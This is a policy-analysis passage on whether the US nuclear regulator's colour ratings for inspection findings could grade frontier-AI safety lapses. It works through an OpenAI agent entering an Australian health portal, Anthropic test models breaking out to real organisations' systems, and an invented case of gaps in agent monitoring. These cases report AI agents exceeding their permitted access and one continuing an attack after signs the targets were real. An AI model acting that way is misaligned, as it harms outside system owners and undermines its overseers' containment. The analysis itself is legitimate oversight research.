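Without such a list, a developer's duty depends largely on what it writes in its own framework, so a developer that promises less has fewer ways to fail. A nuclear licensee also writes its own emergency plan but cannot leave out any of the 16 standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This gives evaluators something definite to test, but a developer could respond by claiming less. Falsifying a claim also doesn't establish how serious the failure is, since the claim might concern a trivial safeguard or the developer's most important one.

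Some of the numbers in AI law would work as fixed limits today. An inspector can establish that a report arrived 80 hours after an incident as easily as the NRC can establish that an alert took 20 minutes. But such limits mostly cover paperwork. Benchmark scores seem more like radiation doses, but according to Jackson and colleagues they show whether a capability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and the best models can reach the top of the scale. The NRC could convert doses into colour ratings because it assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and nobody has established a comparable rule for benchmarks.

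An AI regulator would need to define two attackers, a person who misuses or steals a model and the model itself acting against its developer. For cyberattacks, the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK breaks an intrusion into standard steps. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. A regulator could still write a definition without estimating the probability of attack, since the NRC's design basis threat does not include one. But the definition would soon go out of date, because each new model may be able to do things the last one could not.

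Barriers are easier to find. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it uses four layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. During training it confines models in sandboxes that restrict their privileges, in virtual machines, and behind network boundaries that cut the computers off from the internet. An inspector could count these as three barriers. The NRC would first ask whether they stand in separate places, since it counts a door and its alarm as one barrier. For AI, the equivalent test is whether a single skill would defeat several barriers. A model that is good at finding software flaws might get through the sandbox and the virtual machine by the same kind of attack, so counting both would overstate the protection. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out, and if outsiders saw the results, they could learn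 which barriers are independent.

There is no panel outside the companies that could rate a finding by agreed attributes. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The accord gives each company's board committee a similar role, but the committee works for the company whose lapses it would judge. Embedded evaluators are more independent, though not completely. When METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to the article on the California legislature's website. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating serious problems, which would at least establish who hears about a finding.

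### How far the risk models have got

Researchers have begun to build risk models for AI like those the NRC uses for equipment such as pumps. The NRC published the first large study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975, and began to assign colours to findings based on calculated risk 25 years later. It had equipment failure records, component tests and a short list of ways a core could overheat. AI systems are harder to model because they can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, their reasoning is opaque, and they work in open-ended settings.

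*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a framework in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each could lead from a feature of the AI system to harm in society, and assign it a risk band while recording their assumptions. Of the AI methods, this looks most like the NRC's colour bands, but its bands describe the risk of a whole system rather than of a single finding. An assessor could rate a finding by running the assessment twice, with and without the lapse. But most lapses would probably leave the system in the same broad band, so nearly every finding would appear to make no difference.

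Barrett and colleagues attempt actual quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They use the MITRE steps to model AI-assisted cyberattacks and estimate how AI changes four things: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. In simplified form:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

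They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. To rate a finding, an analyst would instead need to compare AI with a working safeguard to AI with a broken one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using a model cause $200 million of damage a year when its misuse filter works and would cause $500 million if it did not. If the filter fails for 36.5 days, a tenth of a year, the increase is $30 million. But suppose experts' estimates of the yearly damage without the filter range from $250 million to $2 billion. The increase could then be anything from $5 million to $180 million, a 36-fold range. The NRC's White and Yellow bands each span only a factor of ten, so this range could not fit inside either. No regulator has said which colour a $30 million increase should receive, either.

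Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Under that assumption, an AI model with an even chance of succeeding at each of five steps would succeed at all five about 3% of the time. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step always meant success at the others, the chance would be 50%, or 16 times higher. Estimating the correlations between steps is laborious, since five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45.

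An earlier framework by Jackson and others could suit findings better. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each box's probability depends on the boxes before it, and some boxes represent safeguards. An analyst could mark one safeguard as broken and recalculate, as NRC analysts do for a failed pump. However, an ordinary Bayesian network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, and the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially with the network's size.

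People who know both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare, so some researchers use language models as simulated experts to make those estimates. This has a drawback for a regulator, which would be estimating the seriousness of a lapse with the same kind of system that the developer failed to control.

Nobody can check risk models for frontier AI against catastrophes, because none have happened. Records of near misses are also poor, whereas the NRC can at least count accident precursors. Researchers can check only parts of a model, or whether its conclusions survive a change in the inputs. Models that cover a few chosen scenarios also tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. That makes them unsafe for screening, where the NRC prefers to overestimate risk. A lapse rated harmless under such a model might matter in a scenario that nobody had modelled.

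The models may be useful for ranking sooner than for calculating. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard reduces it most. A regulator could use that agreement to decide which lapses deserve a higher rating without assigning numbers to them. Risk management standards allow this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they accept qualitative and semi-quantitative measures as well as quantitative ones.

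### Proposals to borrow from nuclear regulation

Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar mixture in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They note that the nuclear industry combines probabilistic analysis with deterministic analysis of a limited set of accidents. They want AI developers to give firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and estimate probabilities for the rest. But their proposal covers how a developer should show that its system is safe, not how an inspector should grade a broken guarantee.

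*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) borrows something closer to a rating criterion from the NRC, which has clear rules for which events a licensee must report, including events that came nowhere near causing harm. In one 2024 case, a utility notified the agency because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. An AI regulator could write the same kind of rule for a monitoring system that stops working. The paper proposes tying incidents to the claims that companies make in their safety cases, but concedes that this would give companies a reason to claim as little as possible.

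Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for domestic regulation and recommend a single oversight body with technical expertise, incident reporting, and rules requiring developers to show that risks stay below set thresholds. Some would let private firms audit governance and security under public supervision but reserve the most safety-critical model tests for a public body. Hatz describes no proposal to borrow the NRC's method for grading inspection findings.

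Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, made of software, dominated by private companies and quick to change, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz's *Nuclear Analogy* replies that a comparison can still supply concepts and warnings when the two fields differ, but grants that copying a policy directly requires closer similarity. Adopting the NRC's rating tables would be direct copying. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) answers Kapoor's narrower objection, which was about nuclear weapons. It argues that civilian nuclear power is the better parallel for frontier AI, because both need rules for rare disasters whose damage could exceed ordinary compensation.

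The objections matter more for some methods than for others. Open-ended uses make it hard to list every possible accident, which is a serious problem for a risk calculation but a smaller one for a rule about whether a company's monitoring worked. Disagreement about the dangers affects where a regulator draws the line between colours. The pace of change is the hardest objection to answer because it applies to every method. The NRC's new emergency planning ratings took effect more than three years after the commissioners approved them. An AI regulator that took as long would be applying criteria written for models that companies had replaced long before.

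## Three AI cases rated with the NRC's methods

This section rates three AI lapses to help test whether the NRC's methods suit frontier AI. The colour ratings are illustrative. No regulator has rated these cases, and no agency has adopted the criteria used here, which are adapted from the NRC's rules. The first two cases happened in 2026, and the third is a hypothetical audit finding.

All three ratings assume that the developer broke a written standard, since NRC inspectors don't give a lapse a colour unless it broke one. A developer's own commitments could serve as the standard, as some of a licensee's self-imposed requirements do in emergency planning. Otherwise the regulator would have to write a standard first.

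### A late warning about a health portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health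 portal* (2026).

The closest NRC tool is the planning standard for notification. A version for AI developers could require that a developer be able to alert the owner of any outside system that its models have entered without permission, within 72 hours of discovering the entry. Illinois sets the same limit for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, so the number has at least a precedent. The colours can follow the NRC's examples for alerting state agencies:

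| Rating | What the developer's process could not do |
|---|---|
| Yellow | Alert any affected owner within 72 hours |
| White | Alert all affected owners within 72 hours, though it could reach some |
| Green | Send follow-up information after the first alert |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice after it discovered the breach. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government had received no notification before 10 September, so none of its agencies heard within 72 hours. If the delay reflects how OpenAI's process worked, the function counts as lost and the finding is Yellow.

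The finding is arguably White, the colour for a degraded function, because OpenAI's email still let Services Australia confirm the weakness by 15 September. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the alert. A late alert helps the owner repair the system, but it cannot stop someone else from using the same weakness in the meantime. The NRC limited this kind of argument for reactors by setting a 15-minute deadline. The 72-hour limit would do the same here, but only because the invented criterion fixes the alert's purpose in advance.

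The inspector would also have to decide whether the process was bad or staff failed to follow a good one. When staff fail to follow a good process in a real event, the NRC rates the finding by the class of the emergency. AI regulators have no such classes. Under the NRC's 2015 colours, the finding would be White if the breach were equivalent to an Alert, the second-lowest class, and Green if it were equivalent to an Unusual Event. But NRC guidance treats a delay that the licensee could have foreseen and prevented as a likely fault in the plan as well, and the inspector then uses the more severe colour. A month's delay is hard to explain as a slip by staff, so Yellow is the most defensible rating.

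That rating covers the smaller part of the delay. The portal's owner went 83 days without a warning, and 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. An alert on 15 August, at the 72-hour limit, would have come only 26 days earlier than the actual one. Under the NRC's "should have known" rule, an inspector could count from an earlier date if OpenAI had missed a chance to notice the breach. To use that rule, a regulator would have to say how often a developer must review what its agents have done. The regulator could also make detection a separate function for the inspector to rate.

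It also matters who receives the alert. A nuclear emergency plan names the agencies that the licensee must alert directly. An AI developer cannot list every organisation whose systems its agents might enter, so the regulator would have to name one recipient for all such alerts, such as a national cyber security office. Australia's National Office of Cyber Security learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia, Information Age reports. A direct alert would have avoided that delay, though an inspector could not blame OpenAI for all of it, since Services Australia had the message.

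### Tests with an open route to the internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, left some exercises connected to the real internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and in the most serious incident they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

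The earliest breach dates from April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, in a review of 141,006 runs that it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

An inspector would record one finding, the failure to check that the exercises were sealed off, because the NRC rates a deficiency with several examples by its worst example. Anthropic says live monitoring and careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

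The NRC's security matrix is designed for plants that keep attackers out of a protected area, so the inspector has to reverse it for a test environment, which is meant to keep the model in. The NRC rates an intruder getting in undetected and uncontrolled as high impact. The equivalent here is a model getting out undetected and uncontrolled, which happened, so the impact is high. If the route had been open but no model had used it, the impact would have been medium, and every colour in the next table would be one step lower.

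Three of the NRC's exploitability factors can be made to fit:

- Duration. The fault lasted at least from April to July, which is Level II. But Anthropic dates the first breach and not the misconfiguration, and NRC inspectors must assume more than a year when they cannot establish how long a programme fault lasted. That would make it Level III.
- Dependence on one barrier. Anthropic ran these models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, and says this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. That resembles a detection system with a single point of failure, which is Level III.
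- Visibility. Staff with access to the transcripts could have found the fault, as they did within two days of looking. That is Level II.

| Factors counted | Levels | Average | Result | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, from April | II | 2 | II | White |
| Duration and single barrier | II, III | 2.5 | III | Yellow |
| Duration, single barrier and visibility | II, III, II | 2.33 | II | White |
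| The same three, with unknown duration | III, III, II | 2.67 | III | Yellow |

Counting the single barrier raises the finding from White to Yellow. Also counting the fact that many employees could have noticed the fault lowers it back to White, although that fact hardly makes the lapse less serious. The NRC requires the inspector to count every applicable factor, so only the last two rows are legitimate. The choice between them depends on when the misconfiguration began, which the two companies' records may show.

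### What exploitability means when the actor is the model

Exploitability in the NRC's matrix assumes a hostile attacker, and on that reading the Anthropic lapse was barely exploitable, even though the models got into three organisations' systems. The models were following an instruction to attack, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions).

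A regulator could instead define exploitability as the chance that a model would use the opening in the course of its work, whatever the reason. An inspector would then give more weight to the number of runs than to the number of days, because a model, unlike a human attacker, can find an open route within a single run. Visibility to staff or the public would matter less, because the model is already inside and does not need to be told about the opening.

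One advantage of the new definition over the old one is that developers can measure it. Nobody can stage a thousand real attacks on a power plant, but a developer can run a model a thousand times in a sealed copy of the faulty environment and count how often it gets out. Anthropic's review gives a first, rough rate of 6 breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate is rough because the exercises differed and four of the six breaches came from the same one. At that rate, a laboratory that made 100,000 such runs in a month would expect about four breaches, while the NRC's matrix would put a fault that lasted under 30 days at Level I for duration.

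The rate would also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after signs emerged that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. If the pattern holds, the newest model would be less likely to exploit the same open route, and a regulator would have to decide whether a lapse deserves a lower rating because the model happened to behave better. The NRC already considers a person's character in this way when it rates wrongly granted access.

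### Monitoring that covers 60% of the work

In this invented case, a developer has promised its regulator that automatic systems watch all of its internal AI agents while they work. An auditor finds that the monitoring covers only 60% of the agents' workloads. The other 40% moved to new servers five months ago, and nobody connected the monitoring there. Some of the agents on those servers can change the code that trains the company's next model. The developer kept complete logs, and staff read a sample of them every week.

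Counts of functions, attackers or barriers don't apply here, so the case goes to the equivalent of Appendix M. The nearest comparison for the initial evaluation is the siren table in the emergency planning rules. A plant with 40% of its sirens out for five months because of poor maintenance would get a White finding, because more than 24% were out for over 90 days. The finding would be Yellow if more than 40% were out or if the outage lasted more than six months.

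The case is therefore borderline Yellow. The arithmetic behind the siren limits puts it within Yellow, because 40% of the system being silent for 150 days is equivalent to the whole system being silent for 60 days, and Yellow starts at about 36. The comparison rules out Green and Red, which the emergency planning rules reserve for failures in real events.

| Attribute | Evidence in the invented case | Effect on severity |
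|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | A weekly reading of logs stood in for an automatic control | Raises it |
| Safety margin | No standard says how much coverage is enough | Unknown |
| Extent of condition | Every workload on the new servers | Raises it |
| Degree of degradation | No live monitoring at all on those workloads | Raises it |
| Exposure time | Five months | Raises it |
| Recovery actions | Complete logs allow a later search, but it cannot stop an attack in progress | Lowers it slightly |
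| Additional attributes | Some agents could change training code | Raises it |

NRC Appendix M gives some help with the first row. It says engineered safeguards are preferable to routines that people carry out, and it warns against relying too much on routines to make up for a missing safeguard. An auditor would also check whether the same people set up the monitoring and the network limits on the new servers, because the mistake that removed one might have weakened the other.

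Yellow is easier to defend because the starting point was borderline and most of the evidence raises the severity. A panel could still choose White if it weighed the logs heavily, particularly if a search of them found nothing. If the unmonitored agents had only drafted internal documents, White would be the natural result. Coverage would be 60% in both cases, so the percentage is of little use without a description of what the other 40% could do. The NRC similarly adjusts for distance from the plant when it rates a loss of public warning.

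### Trying the dose method

The Australian breach could be rated by dose, using the number of records exposed as the dose. OpenAI found no sign that the agent reached any patient records, so the dose would be zero and the finding would be Green or minor, compared with Yellow for the late notification. The Anthropic breaches exposed several hundred rows of data, but there is no limit to compare that with. California's law on frontier AI sets a numerical threshold for harm, but both cases are far below it.

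The audit case has no harm to measure, but it does have an exposure, which is the time agents worked without monitoring. If the developer's agents worked 10,000 hours a day in total and 40% of those hours were unmonitored, the exposure over five months would be 600,000 hours. This resembles a collective dose, except that a rem is already weighted for harm and nobody has worked out comparable weights for an hour of an agent's work. An hour with access to training code may be far more dangerous than a thousand hours of summarising documents. There is also no evidence that harm rises in proportion to hours, as the NRC assumes it does with dose.

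Even with a good measure of harm, the dose method would be a poor way to rate the cases above. NRC staff designed the security ratings to identify declining performance early enough to increase oversight before performance becomes unacceptable, and a method that rates lapses only after they cause harm cannot do that. The dose method might still suit lapses that cause frequent, small and countable losses, such as leaks of personal data, where a regulator could set a limit per person or per incident.

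### What a regulator would have to write first

| Case | What the rating had to invent | What an AI regulator would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Health portal | The function, the 72-hour limit and the match with emergency classes | Notification and detection functions, a standing recipient, a schedule for reviewing logs, and classes of incident |
| Open route to the internet | The model as attacker, the test environment as protected area, and the meaning of each factor | A containment standard, a reference attacker that can be a model, and a rule for combining factors |
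| 60% monitoring | The siren comparison and the direction of each attribute, besides the facts themselves | A minimum level of coverage, a unit for measuring it, and a ranking of agents by what they can do |
| Dose method | The count of unmonitored hours | A unit of harm, a limit, and evidence linking the two |

Most of these are matters for a regulator to decide. It could settle the notification deadline, the recipient and the schedule for reviewing logs after one consultation. The reference attacker and the ranking of agents need technical work that would have to continue as models change. The dose inputs depend on evidence that does not exist, so waiting for them would delay everything else.

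In the audit case, the auditor would not need a panel if the regulator had already written a monitoring function with a coverage limit. An agency could begin with panels and replace them with fixed criteria for recurring kinds of lapse, as the NRC did for radioactive material in the wrong package.

### Criteria that go out of date

AI models change faster than regulators write rules. The revision history of the NRC's emergency planning procedure lists editions in April and December 2000, then in 2003, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2026. Criteria that describe what an AI model can do would be obsolete after a gap like the 11 years between the last two editions. The three Anthropic models were all in use within a few months of each other, yet they reacted in three different ways to the same kind of mistake.

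The best reply is to keep the models' abilities out of the criteria wherever possible. A rule that a developer must warn the owner of a breached system within 72 hours applies equally to a weak model and a strong one. Where a criterion has to mention an attacker, it can refer to the most capable model the developer has trained, so that it becomes stricter as models improve, without a new edition. But the same open route could then be White at one company and Yellow at another, and inspectors would need tests of the newest model before they could rate anything.

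The NRC can also move faster than the long gaps suggest. It revised its first emergency planning procedure within nine months, partly because of comments from its regional offices. An AI regulator would probably always need to revise its procedures that quickly.

### No past findings to test against

NRC staff could check the security matrix against 35 old findings before they adopted it. An AI regulator has records of incidents instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects them. Its entry on the Anthropic breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the unauthorized access to misconfigured test environments. Such an entry is useful for counting incidents, but to rate the company, an inspector would also need to know when the misconfiguration began and who could have seen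 it. An incident monitor will also contain few lapses that caused no trouble, even though these should be the most common kind.

The loss is smaller than it seems, because the NRC's test could show only that the new tool agreed with the old one. Even with no history, a new regulator could have separate teams of inspectors rate the same written cases. It could start with the three cases here, and the teams would probably disagree on the 60% finding.

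AI developers also have more raw data than any nuclear regulator ever had. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in its search, and OpenAI reviewed billions. A regulator could have a usable file of lapses within a year or two if it required developers to record the same few facts about each lapse they found in such reviews, such as when it began, when it was discovered and which safeguards were in place. Developers would still decide where to look, so the file would contain little about lapses they had not searched for.

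### Criteria that developers can game

In the audit case, a developer that had promised to monitor half of its agents would have kept that promise with 60% coverage. A developer can also choose what counts as a workload. If it monitors 600 small jobs and leaves 400 large ones unmonitored, it can report 60% coverage even if the 400 do nearly all the work. It can also put off discovering a breach, which delays the start of the 72-hour clock.

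The NRC has had to deal with similar incentives, and some of its rules would carry over. Its planning standards bind every licensee whatever the licensee's own plan says, so a licensee gains nothing by promising little. When a licensee discovers a problem late, the NRC counts the delay from the first missed opportunity to find it. It treats a programme fault of unknown duration as more than a year old, which gives licensees a reason to keep good records. To address the choice of workloads, the regulator would itself have to define the unit and weight it by what the agents can do.

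AI oversight should not adopt the security matrix's averaging, because it would give a developer's lawyers good reason to search for middling factors like the one that turned the Anthropic finding White. A table that gives a colour for each combination of duration and safeguards would avoid this problem.

Strict ratings could also discourage developers from looking for breaches. Anthropic found its breaches in a voluntary review, and OpenAI found the Australian one by searching old runs. If every discovery led to a Yellow finding, developers might make their next reviews narrower. A regulator could treat flaws that a developer finds in its own tests as leniently as the NRC treats weaknesses that licensees find in their own emergency exercises. That leniency would be harder to justify once a model had entered someone else's systems, because the owner needs the warning even if the developer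 deserves credit for finding the breach.
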